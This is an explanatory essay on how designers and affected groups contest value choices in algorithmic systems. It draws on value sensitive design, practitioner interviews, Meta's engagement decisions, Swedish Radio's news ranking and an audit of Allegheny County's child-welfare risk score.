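# How designers and affected groups contest and negotiate values in deployed algorithmic systems

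## Values, affected groups and the kinds of disagreement

Governments and companies use software to sort people and order what people see. A welfare office may use it to pick which claims to investigate, a court may use it to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a video site might use it to choose the next clip. An algorithmic system is the software together with the staff, data and rules around it. Each system favours some of the things people care about over others, and the people it affects often object to the result.

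Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which covers clean air and morning tea as well as justice. The values that most often cause trouble in algorithmic systems are fairness, privacy, safety and efficiency. A value choice is a design or policy decision that favours one value, or one reading of a value, over another, whether or not its makers saw it that way. Those makers, here called designers, include the officials or managers who commission a system, the engineers who build it and the staff who run it. An affected group consists of people whose lives the system changes, even if they never use it and nobody asked them about it.

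### Decision systems and recommender systems

A decision system scores, sorts or selects people for a benefit, a burden or an investigation. Its designers begin with a target, the outcome the software should predict. They collect past cases with known outcomes, pick the features the software may use (age, income, earlier contact with the agency), and fit a statistical model that links these features to the outcome. The model produces a number for each new case, and someone sets a threshold above which the case goes to an investigator or the judge reads "high risk". Usually nobody can observe what the agency cares about, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) points out that courts want to know about future crime but hold records of arrests, so re-arrest stands in for crime. *Algorithmic bias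 and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020), drawing on the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, lists where disadvantage can enter: the definition of the target, the past cases, the choice of features, and features that track membership of a group so closely that deleting race or sex from the records changes little.

A recommender system chooses and orders the items that each person sees. A quick first step narrows perhaps millions of posts, videos or products to some hundreds of candidates, such as items from accounts the person follows or items that similar people liked. A model then estimates how likely the person is to click each candidate, watch it to the end, share it or hide it. Designers give each predicted action a weight, and the software adds up the weighted estimates and ranks the items by their totals. The person's response becomes data for the next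 round. These actions are imperfect proxies for satisfaction. *VSD in Practice*, a teaching guide from Northeastern University, warns that long visits to a website may come from people who are lost and frustrated.

The effects of one kind of system are easier to see than those of the other. Someone who loses a benefit usually knows it, while someone whose work drops in a ranking may never find out. A column in Communications of the ACM gives an example from web search, which ranks items in a similar way. A Google search for "Cameroon" returned Wikipedia, the CIA, the US State Department and the BBC near the top, and the first site from Cameroon appeared on the fourth page.

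### Why a system needs value choices

Suppose a city has more kitchens than its inspectors can visit and wants software to rank them for inspection. A snack bar has a 40 per cent chance of a serious hygiene violation and serves 50 meals a day. A hospital canteen has a 10 per cent chance and serves 600. The snack bar ranks first, by four to one, if the target is violations found per visit, but the canteen ranks first, by three to one, if the target is meals served from an unsafe kitchen (0.10 × 600 = 60 expected meals a day, against 0.40 × 50 = 20). Both calculations are correct, and more data would not show which target to use, because that depends on what the city wants inspections to achieve.

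The percentages depend on earlier choices. If inspectors used to visit one district more than others, the records contain more violations from that district. If the city adds complaints from diners, the scores will skew towards places whose customers know the complaints number and are comfortable calling it.

If the city drew lots instead, every owner would have the same chance of a visit, and Mulligan and colleagues cite the philosopher John Broome on why people find lotteries fair. But a lottery would miss some hazards that a targeted list would catch, so it puts equal treatment of owners ahead of the safety of diners. Leaving the list to each inspector's experience is also a value choice, and outsiders can hardly examine it. Mulligan and colleagues similarly conclude that designers have no truly neutral option when choosing among mathematical measures of fairness, several of which cannot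 hold at once.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s onwards, is the best-known method for helping designers make value choices knowingly. It considers both direct stakeholders, who work with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are all the other people the system affects. Friedman and colleagues cite medical records software, which designers have often shaped around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy. In the inspection example, the inspectors are direct stakeholders, while most owners, cooks and diners are indirect ones.

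The work consists of three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats, using the findings of each to correct the others. In a conceptual investigation, the team identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, and defines each value. In an empirical investigation, it uses interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to find out how people understand and rank those values, and whether they act as they say. In a technical investigation, it studies how features of existing technology help or hinder a value, or builds something that serves the value better.

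An early project on web cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise a visitor, went through all three. The researchers divided informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement, then checked five years of Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers against these criteria. Both browsers accepted every cookie by default in 1999, as they had in 1995. The team redesigned a browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. After trials of the redesign, they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests start to agree without thinking.

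In another project, researchers gave workers in windowless offices a large screen with a live view of a nearby plaza, hoping to improve the workers' health and mood. They then realised that people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, because they were appearing on the screen without knowing it. The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30, and found that women were more concerned about privacy than men, whether the audience was one viewer or millions.

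The method gives a team no rule for deciding whose values should prevail when it finds such a conflict. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict as a constraint to design around. Where no design serves both sides, they recommend "a good deal of discussion among the stakeholders". They also suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. This helps a team decide whom to study, but not what to do when a few people would suffer badly and many would gain a little.

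Their most developed answer comes from UrbanSim, a program that simulates the growth of a city over twenty years or more. Its makers committed themselves to having the software itself support fairness, accountability and democracy. They left all other values, such as affordable housing, open space, property rights or short commutes, to the users, who pick the indicators they care about and compare policies by them. This seems a sensible division for a tool that informs a public debate and leaves the decision to elected officials. It does not carry over to a decision system, because the inspectors need a single list to work from.

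Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, report a criticism of value-based design methods by JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves. The critics object that these methods have designers identify a value and then apply it, as though its meaning were settled before the design began. They would rather treat a value as a hypothesis that designers test in the situation at hand. Someone must still judge the results of that test. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, accept that some criteria exclude one another and argue that people beyond the technical team must take part in negotiating between them.

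The method can strengthen the weaker side in a dispute. Friedman and colleagues describe a standards committee about to adopt a protocol that threatens privacy. If a design team can show a workable alternative, citizens and advocacy groups can answer the claim that the committee had no other reasonable choice.

### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people will never mean the same thing by some of the words they share, but that their disputes over them are still genuine. He imagined a sport, something like skittles, with no points and no referee, in which "the champions" are whichever team plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and a third for spin. All of them learned from the same admired earlier team, and each can point to something in that team's play that it has carried forward.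 Supporters give reasons and sometimes persuade a waverer, but no general principle ranks speed above direction.

Gallie set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept praises some achievement that has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and the achievement's form can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways. Each party also knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some understanding of their criteria. The last two conditions are that all the rival uses descend from an example whose authority everyone accepts, and that it is plausible that the rivalry develops the achievement better than a quick victory for one side would. These two exclude cases in which people have merely confused two ideas under one name. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds the original thesis so obscure that interpretations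 of it have diverged, but its core is easy to recognise in practice. Social justice, one of Gallie's examples, can mean that people receive what they merit, or that all who co-operate receive what a worthwhile life requires. A benefits office that works by one of these ideas will look unjust to people who hold the other.

Mulligan and colleagues applied the idea to fairness in software. Their main case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received high-risk scores at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a given score meant the same risk of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race. Mulligan and colleagues interpret this as a dispute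 between two sides who agreed about how the tool performed but disagreed about what fairness requires. They leave the definition open and propose that people in such a dispute spell out what justifies their idea of fairness, how it relates to justice in society, who or what can violate it, whom it protects, what it provides, and in which setting and period it applies.

The case is less clear for privacy. Mulligan, Koopman and Doty (2016), in *Privacy is an essentially contested concept*, argue that disputes over its meaning are inherent in the concept and let it adapt to new technology. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, objects that people mostly agree on whether they have privacy and argue about whether they want it. His example is a country that publishes tax returns but where some well-connected people keep theirs secret. The country could fix this by publishing every return or by publishing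 none. By contrast, if it treated only some citizens unjustly, nobody would propose to fix that by treating everyone unjustly.

The test picks out a real difference, and many disputes over data are about how much privacy to give up for something else, but O'Hara overstates the agreement about what privacy means. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, still defends his view of privacy as a family of related problems against María Angel and Ryan Calo, who want clear boundaries around the concept. He argues that narrow definitions lead courts and compliance staff to overlook real harms. Engineers differ too. In *Lost in translation?*, a study of AI-based technology for assisted living, "privacy" covers both protecting data from outsiders and keeping the system itself from intruding into a person's space. A camera with perfect encryption would protect the data but could still intrude.

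The sports supporters in Gallie's example can argue forever because the sport continues without a verdict. Software can't run without a rule, so whoever writes the rule temporarily decides the argument for everyone else. When many values are involved, the same need for a rule leads designers to a single alignment target, which is the one objective, rule set or preference model they build a system to satisfy.

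### Five disagreements

Two people who both call a system unfair may want quite different things done about it. It helps to separate five disagreements, each of which could arise over the restaurant inspections:

1. Which value comes first: diners want the most dangerous kitchens visited at once, while owners care more about an even spread of visits.
2. What a value means: all the owners want fair inspections, but some mean an equal chance of a visit for every kitchen and others mean equal treatment for kitchens with equal records.
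3. How to measure it: everybody accepts danger to diners as the target, and they dispute whether complaints are a usable proxy for it.
4. Whether the system should exist: a cooks' union wants no scores at all and asks the city to hire more inspectors.
5. Who may decide: residents who could live with the formula object that the health department and a contractor chose it without them.

People can disagree about what a value means or about whether a system should exist at all. Northeastern University's guide uses free expression as an example of a value with a disputed meaning. A platform that defines it as the absence of censorship will moderate as little as possible, whereas one that wants as many people as possible to speak will remove the abuse that drives some of them away. On whether a system should exist, Friedman and colleagues cite a thought experiment by the usability researcher Jakob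 Nielsen, in which software checks unemployment claims for fraud by asking applicants many personal questions and comparing the answers. Some people would find the software unacceptable even if it were very easy to use. Fish and Stark also argue that some problems do not suit a formal model, and note that some critics want such models out of whole sectors.

Most real disputes contain several of these disagreements at once. The argument over COMPAS began with the meaning of fairness, but it also concerns measurement, since arrest records reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest. Whether the system should exist is also in dispute, and Mulligan and colleagues point out that messages reminding defendants of their court dates might serve some of the same ends. A better proxy for crime than arrests would not satisfy people who want the score abolished. When an agency hands questions of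 priority, meaning and measurement to its engineers as technical work, it has also decided who may answer them, usually without saying so.

### Contestation and negotiation

Affected groups can pursue any of these disagreements through contestation or negotiation. Contestation is open challenge to a value choice, by objection, audit, appeal, lawsuit, protest or refusal. In negotiation, parties who disagree about a value choice try to reach terms that each can accept. A restaurant owner is contesting when they appeal a score, as is a newspaper when it recalculates the whole list and publishes the errors. The health department, owners and residents are negotiating when they meet and agree to count meals served as well as past violations.

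People can contest a system without anyone's consent, but negotiation requires a counterpart who has the power to change the system and is willing to use it, so a consultation whose results the designers may ignore hardly counts as negotiation. One often leads to the other, as when a lawsuit prompts an agency to negotiate or failed talks end in a protest. How far a challenge gets also depends on contestability, the degree to which people can challenge a system's outputs or design and get them changed. An owner may be able to correct a wrong entry in the kitchen's record but have no way to question the formula. Yurrita and colleagues note that contestability has become a recognised value for algorithmic systems, but that there is little guidance so far on what it requires.

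The timing of discussions about values tends to make contestation more likely. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, people generally start to discuss the values in a technology after its design and launch, when users face decisions that others have already made for them.

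## How organisations invoke values and what happens to them in practice

Many organisations publish their values long before anyone disputes a particular system. In November 2021, 193 countries adopted a UNESCO agreement on the ethics of AI. Large technology companies' own lists of values usually include fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, note that these lists overlap little with UNESCO's, which promotes diversity, inclusion, harmony and the avoidance of harm. Somebody then has to apply the values to a particular product.

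In *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues use ethnographies (long observation of people in their own settings) from five European countries to examine what happens when people invoke public values. These are values people hold collectively, such as privacy, autonomy, solidarity and equality. Critics often accuse big technology companies of sacrificing them to efficiency and accuracy. Moats and colleagues warn that people who invoke public values without specifying what they are and how anyone is to realise them can also end up with the opposite of what they wanted. The paper lists five such problems: value narrowing, value tickboxing, value pushing, value mismatch and value projection. They arise when a value loses its connection to local circumstances, to the people who must put it into practice, or to other values.

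In *Finding the value of values*, a commentary on the paper, Scharlach argues that many other kinds of value, and even single value words, are as hard to pin down as public values. Scharlach also thinks ethnography alone cannot capture how values change as people specify them, and wants researchers to connect everyday practice with policy debates and people's visions of the digital future.

### Distinctiveness at Swedish Radio

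Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, has an obligation to be distinct. Its editors used to arrange the news by hand on around 40 websites and playlists, 26 of them local. The system that took over the ranking still starts with an editor. As the broadcaster's head of digital news development, Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, explains, the duty editor rates each story in three ways before publication:

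- Size: extraordinary, large, standard or light.
- "SR values": whether the story covers a neglected community, carries the voices of people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotion, tells its story well in sound, or grew out of a dialogue with listeners.
- Life span: short for traffic news, long for an investigation, standard for most things.

The software turns the ratings into a score, which sets the story's place in the list and starts to fall as soon as the story is published. An important story with high marks for SR values might start at 25 points and lead the list. A couple of hours later, a new but ordinary story would overtake it. Local newsrooms began letting the software rank stories in September 2020. According to the trade-press article *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (The Fix, 2024), the broadcaster's tools for arranging news were saving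 time in 33 newsrooms four years later.

*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, traces how this changed reporters' work. The rating categories favoured what the study calls radiophonic authenticity, meaning sounds that convey a specific place and the feeling of being there. Reporters left their desks more often and experimented more with sound, which Zachrison also reports with some pride. The study attributes the main effects on the organisation to the categories rather than the ranking. The categories raised the standing of certain kinds of work, and the ratings gave managers a steady supply of data for auditing newsrooms and intervening in them. *Managing Public Service*, another study of the project, also found that managers used the project to collect data about journalists' work for various purposes, although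 its outward aim was to automate the sorting of news.

Few value words are translated into ratings as carefully as "distinctive" was here. Editors rate the stories, where a commercial site might count clicks, and local desks rate their own so that the capital's idea of news does not prevail everywhere. The word's meaning still narrowed. A story that a reporter pieces together from court records may be as distinctive as one recorded on a fishing quay, but it will probably earn fewer marks for voices and location. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this risk value capture. *Value Capture* defines it as what happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simplified, typically numerical versions of them, and the simple versions come to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen's examples include step counts and citation rates.

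The capture at Swedish Radio seems to have been partial. Local desks rated most stories "standard", which frustrated the project's managers because the software needs a range of ratings to produce a lively mix. Editors also argued about the ratings, asking for instance why an investigation that had taken months should count as a standard item. They were still debating what good public radio is, but they now used the form's categories to do so.

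### The people who have to apply the words

The Swedish editors had a form to fill in, but many technology workers had less guidance when two research teams interviewed them in 2022. Varanasi and Goyal spoke to 23 people at 10 organisations, including engineers, designers, managers and policy advisers, who were trying to put "responsible AI" values into products. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who build recommender systems at seven companies, each with over a billion customers a year. People who agree to such interviews probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, so ordinary practice may have been worse than these accounts suggest.

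In some organisations the work began with individuals, whom a programme manager at a large company called "responsible innovation vigilantes". They could choose values that suited their own product, but they did the work on top of their normal jobs and often without credit. Two interviewees described giving it up. Others took on the work by default. A product manager at an energy company took charge of the subject because new compliance rules seemed to be coming and nobody else wanted the extra work.

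Elsewhere, management chose the values. An engineer on conversation software imagined that most of the discussion had "happened above my pay grade", since the project arrived with its ethics approved and values fixed. Orders from management worked fairly well for privacy and trust, which already had support across the company, but less well for vaguer values such as safety. Some companies set up central teams to advise on these, but product teams did not always know that the advisers existed or whom to contact. The manager of one such programme described the arrangement as "hodgepodge", which gave the paper its title.

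All the recommender engineers worked at companies with a specialist fairness team, but they usually met it late. They first agreed with the lawyers and the data team which data they could use, then built the model, tested it on past data and released it to real users. The fairness team typically commented only after that, sometimes on a design the engineers had already changed. All 11 interviewees spent more than half their time building and testing models, and a tenth or less on fairness. Most could decide whether to act on the fairness team's comments. One said that the engineers would normally just remove a feature if the fairness team objected to it, but that anything laborious would need "another broader discussion". In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues found that data staff in a public agency, the Dutch police, also exercise discretion and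 are aware of public values.

The engineers much preferred dealing with the lawyers. When lawyers refused something, they did so clearly, with reasons, and before anyone had built anything. Several engineers wished for fairness guidelines of the same kind. But lawyers could be clear partly because they were answering narrow questions, such as whether a model may use a particular sensitive attribute. Answering that question controls the model's inputs but not its outputs, because, as Simon, Wong and Rieder pointed out, other features can correlate with the excluded attribute. Yan and colleagues doubt that fairness rules could be as rigid and simple as legal ones and still work.

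### How teams settled conflicts

Where the law did not settle the choice, the recommender engineers had no set procedure for choosing between groups of users, or between users and content suppliers. They mostly relied on experience. An engineer would start with a hunch about who might be disadvantaged, write a measure to check it, release the model, and write more measures as users' behaviour revealed unexpected problems. A typical project ended with more than five new measures. Some engineers faced thousands of user groups and had too little data on many of them to compare results.

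Many of the choices were between compatible values. One engineer wanted to treat content creators evenly across regions, genders and religions, and also to stop sellers with government subsidies from crowding out others. The system could have served both aims, but the engineers had time for only some of the work, so they had to rank one kind of fairness above another. Half of the interviewees also struggled to reuse colleagues' earlier measures because nobody had written down what the measures were for. The working definition of fairness could therefore change from one project to the next without anyone deciding to change it.

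Varanasi and Goyal found that when values conflicted, teams often prioritised the familiar ones. Teams tended to deal with privacy and security before less familiar values. Both had established methods and dedicated departments, and 18 of the 23 interviewees were comfortable discussing them. Teams also gave less priority to values that were hard to measure. Engineers had tools for interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its output, but no comparable test for whether a system avoided harm. Even with these tools, teams sometimes put interpretability behind accuracy, which was easier and cheaper to pursue.

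Work on one value could also damage another. Teams that found their model unfair often collected more demographic data to retrain it, which created a privacy problem. A manager of health software warned that a check requiring equal predictions for every group would flag a correct model as biased, because some ethnic groups have a higher risk of certain illnesses. But if the medical records reflect who gets to see a doctor rather than who falls ill, the check may have found real bias.

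In another case, a contractor's team building software to automate street lighting for a client in the energy sector wanted to give priority to high-crime areas, for safety. The client preferred efficiency, and argued that vandals in those areas would break the lamps again and repairs would pile up. The team's request went into a backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it. The people who used those streets apparently had no part in the discussion. The case supports Scharlach's point about slippery words, because "efficiency" was no more exact than "safety". It could have meant repairing the most lamps for the money, or lighting the way home for the most people.

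### Values levers

Value sensitive design has a reputation in industry for being slow and needing specialists. Katie Shilton, a researcher on ethics in technology design, proposed values levers as a less demanding way to start. These are routine product development activities that get engineers and their colleagues to talk about values and find common ground. Shilton studied how designers use them, and Varanasi and Goyal identified ten kinds of lever among people in a wider range of jobs.

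One user researcher used a structured debate to set a team's priorities. Team members first argued as someone in another role and proposed the values that person would care about, which produced a long list and many disagreements. They then worked through the disagreements until a short list remained. They argued most about diversity and inclusion. The facilitator of another programme wrote controversial prompts for teams to discuss, and phrased them in the team's own voice so they would not feel like outside criticism.

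Other levers use paperwork or expert advice. A model card is a short standard form that records how a team built a model, the population whose data it used and the population the model will score. A colleague with no engineering background can read it and notice if the two populations differ. Some companies held office hours, which were half-hour sessions with an expert and a facilitator. One team came to a session divided over how to make its product explainable and trustworthy. The adviser asked them to imagine a woman who still sees content about babies after a miscarriage. A clear explanation of why she sees it could make things worse.

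A few levers involved people from outside the company. A data scientist at a start-up held a panel on explainability, and the charities and government officials there understood the word differently. An engineer on a healthcare project in India arranged visits to the communities that would use the system, and colleagues who had seldom talked about values began to do so.

The evidence for all this comes from practitioners' own accounts. They report better discussions and less friction, but Varanasi and Goyal did not measure whether the products changed. Someone also needs time to use these methods, and the interviews suggest that this was often one of the overworked volunteers.

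### Meta's three justifications

Conflicts between values also occur at the top of a company, where they are harder to observe. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has publicly justified its policies in three main ways. To advertisers and investors it stresses engagement, meaning how much people use its products and react to what they see. When it prepared to sell shares in 2012, it told them that advertisers could reach over 800 million monthly users with a single purchase. It also claims to serve public debate. It enlisted fact-checkers after the 2016 US election, and in 2020 set out to help four million Americans register to vote. The third justification is wellbeing. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Facebook's feed would favour friends and family over businesses and news outlets. He argued that contact with people one cares about is good for wellbeing,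 and expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. TikTok, Reddit and X use the same three justifications with different emphases, with X stressing free speech and TikTok the care of its users.

Leaked records show that engagement tended to win over other justifications inside Meta. In late 2020, employees learned that users considered many of the most viral posts "bad for the world", so they trained a model to recognise such posts and rank them lower. According to an internal post obtained by The New York Times, the results were good except that people opened Facebook less often, and the company tried a different approach. A document about a proposal to protect public discussion, one of many leaked by former employee Frances Haugen in 2021, includes the line "We wouldn't launch if there was a material trade-off with MSI." MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions",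 was a measure of engagement that guided most teams. Although its name echoes the promise of wellbeing, the measure had become a reason to turn down other improvements.

Leaks are a biased sample, since employees have little reason to leak a decision they agreed with. Meta has also sometimes given up engagement. In 2023 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that Threads, Meta's new rival to X, would not promote politics and hard news, because any extra engagement or revenue was not worth the scrutiny, negativity and risks. That decision favoured wellbeing over public debate, but it also spared the company trouble, so it is weak evidence that Meta will give up engagement or revenue for its other values.

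### Public relations and its uses

Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, observes that technology companies are accused of presenting themselves as driven by values while deploying algorithms that are too often biased, opaque and unfair. Campaigners against corporate globalisation made a similar accusation when they contrasted Nike's advertising with conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Koenig and Rone (2026), in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, distinguish "values shaping", in which companies and governments deliberately build values into AI systems, from "values signaling", in which they try to profit from the values a system is seen to carry. Some insiders share this suspicion. A research director whom Varanasi and Goyal interviewed was helping to make language models explainable, and worried that the company wanted explanations mainly to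 persuade customers to trust and buy its software.

Instagram tested hiding "like" counts in the hope of easing the pressure on teenagers to compare themselves with others. The trial did not improve their experience, but Instagram still offered the option to all users. In an internal discussion, executives had written that the press and parents would take a launch as a sign that Instagram cares about its users. Concern for the company's image changed the product, but the change did little for the teenagers it was supposed to help.

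The interviews suggest the opposite. All the recommender engineers felt explicitly required to make their systems fairer, and they also wanted to. They removed features when the fairness team objected, if this was easy. Varanasi and Goyal found that work on privacy and trust could affect a whole organisation because managers had already committed to those values. Even the Facebook employees who lost the argument over harmful posts had been able to build and test their model and show executives the result.

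The charge is therefore often right about why companies publish their values, but wrong if it means that publishing them has no effect. A published value gives employees a reason to raise a problem and some licence to spend working hours on it, but seldom the power to insist on a change. Easy changes went through, while those that reduced use of the product or needed much engineering time tended to stall. The lawyers could insist because breaking the law carried penalties and because they became involved before the work was done.

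Outside certification might give a stated value similar force. Slee notes that independent fair-trade labels let companies show that their conduct matches their image. Some firms now sell certificates in responsible AI. One such firm's policy director told Varanasi and Goyal that its staff bring a client's legal, business and technical teams together to choose values, test the client's models for bias, and package this work as a certification. This may well help a client with few technical staff. But the client is paying the certifier, which is partly judging its own work.

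## How value choices enter a risk score: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored reports of possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built it, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The county hired outside ethicists and evaluators to review the tool, and published enough about it for others to trace most of the choices in it.

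State law requires an investigation whenever someone reports physical or sexual abuse. A call screener decides whether to send an investigator for other reports, which concern such things as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use and make up about four-fifths of the total. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) puts the workload at more than 80 decisions a day. An unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family, while a wrongly dismissed report may leave a child in danger. The county wanted the tool to reduce both kinds of error and make screeners more consistent.

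### Removal as a proxy for harm

The county wants to know which children will come to harm, but its records do not show that reliably. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes two proxies the designers tried. One model predicted whether a child would enter foster care or another placement outside the home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the first report. The screener saw the higher score.

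The designers dropped the second model from the version the county introduced in December 2018. People in a custody dispute may call the hotline repeatedly, so a high score could reflect a quarrel between adults. Black children are also most over-represented at the reporting stage, and a model that predicts reports carries this imbalance into its scores.

The remaining target was court-ordered removal from the home, which officials decide. Two children in equal danger can face different chances of removal if the agency watches one family more closely than the other. This choice of target therefore disadvantages families whom the agency has treated harshly in the past. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that it is valid to worry that such a model may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child.

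To address the concern, they compared the scores with records from the hospital that treats most of the county's children. The odds of a visit for any injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, and the odds for an injury that suggested abuse were 1.46 times as high. Both links were weaker for Black children (1.41 and 1.23) than for others (1.89 and 1.60). As a control, the team looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause. Across all children, the link with cancer was too weak to distinguish from chance, and the team concluded that the tool identifies only abuse-related risks. But among non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than for injuries that suggested abuse. High scores may partly reflect how ill children are or how often their families use the hospital.

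The designers could have trained the model to predict injuries treated in hospital. Its predictions would then have depended less on officials' past decisions. But most of the reports it scored would have concerned neglect, which may never lead to an injury, so neglected children would probably have been worse off.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The department's 2024 review of the research defines the outcome as removal by a judge, and *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), also on the county's sites, still gives it as foster care placement. The new wording therefore appears to rename the proxy rather than replace it. A parent who reads "harm" will think the score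 predicts what happens to the child at home, but the designers fitted the model to decisions by caseworkers and judges.

### Whose records the model uses

For the 2018 version, the designers took 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one referral. They fitted and tested the model on the 45,801 records in which staff had decided to investigate, so the model reflects the kinds of families that earlier screeners selected.

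The predictors came from the county's child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, mental-health and addiction-treatment records, and from birth records. The first version also used records of public benefits such as food assistance. The designers dropped the benefits records in 2018 only because the data format had changed.

All these records come from public agencies. A parent who pays for private therapy will probably not appear in them, while a parent who receives the same treatment through a public programme will. The county wanted screeners to decide on as much information as possible, but this choice favours families who can afford to stay out of its databases. A narrower alternative was to use child-protection records alone, as researchers including Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan did when they built a similar model in a later trial for California.

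The designers chose among the predictors with LASSO, a statistical method that gives each variable a weight and sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero. It kept 126 of 451 variables. People still decide which variables to give the method and how strict to make it. In a footnote to their report on the first version, the designers called their cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary".

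*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, starts from the footnote. The county gave the auditors anonymised records similar to those used to build the 2018 version, the weights of several versions, and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors recalculated the scores, compared results for Black and other households, and refitted the model without some of its variables. They mainly tested the version in use in 2021, which the county has since replaced. They asked the county for comment twice but had received none when they published.

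The auditors paid particular attention to variables that record whether someone has ever been in a system. One marks a household if any member has ever been on juvenile probation. Another does the same for the county jail, including for people who were never convicted. Parents can do nothing to remove either mark. The probation variable marked 27 per cent of referrals involving Black households and 9 per cent of other referrals. The jail variable marked 65 per cent and 40 per cent respectively.

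### Equal accuracy, different families

The designers wanted the model to have a high area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The audited model had an AUC of 0.739, which means that if you paired a case that had the predicted outcome with one that didn't, the model would rank the two in the wrong order about 26 times in a hundred. When the auditors refitted it without the juvenile-probation records, the AUC was 0.737, or two more wrongly ordered pairs in a thousand. Leaving out all the "ever" variables instead also gave 0.737. Removing the mental-health and addiction records, or all three sets at once, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

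Several models can predict an outcome about equally well while using different variables, and still disagree about individual families. Statisticians call this model multiplicity. Leaving out the probation records would have reduced, by more than 10 per cent, the share of families with a probation history whom the tool labelled high risk. Accuracy barely fell without the records. Had it fallen sharply, the county could have argued that it needed them to protect children. Instead, the designers had to decide on other grounds whether an old probation record should count against a family. They made this policy choice while selecting variables, without a public debate.

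The argument is limited because the AUC summarises the ranking of all children, so two models with nearly the same AUC may still perform differently among the highest scores, where the county applies its threshold. Removing the "ever" variables would also have left most of the racial gap in place. Among referrals naming five or more people, the tool recommended investigation for 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points that fell to 15.6 without those variables.

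The mental-health and addiction records led to a separate dispute about disability. The auditors found people whose data differed only in that one person's alleged abuser had a record of such treatment, which raised the score by up to three points. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital in 2021 because she was not eating enough, and the county took her into custody. Lauren has an attention disorder that can affect memory, and Andrew has lasting effects from a stroke. They complained of disability discrimination to the US Justice Department. Their lawyer said the department opened an investigation in February 2023. Putnam-Hornstein replied that every child-welfare risk assessment she knew of, on paper or computer, considers parents' mental health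 and drug use. That is a reason to think the information is relevant, but the audit suggests that this model would have worked almost as well without it.

### From a probability to a label

The model estimates each child's probability of removal from home, but screeners do not see it. The designers divided the children in their test data, from 2010 to 2014, into twenty equal groups by estimated probability and numbered the groups from 1 to 20. A score of 20 means that a child's estimate falls in the range of the top five per cent of those children. Fewer than half the children with that score are later removed from home, but a screener might easily read it as near-certainty of removal. Showing the probability would have made this clear, which would have helped families with high scores.

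The designers also had to combine several children's scores into one result for the household. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The hotline report concerns the five-year-old. The tool could show the screener all three scores, or only the five-year-old's. It instead takes the highest score, the 15-year-old's 18, and because the referral includes a child under 16, it labels the whole family high risk. The screener sees that label but no scores.

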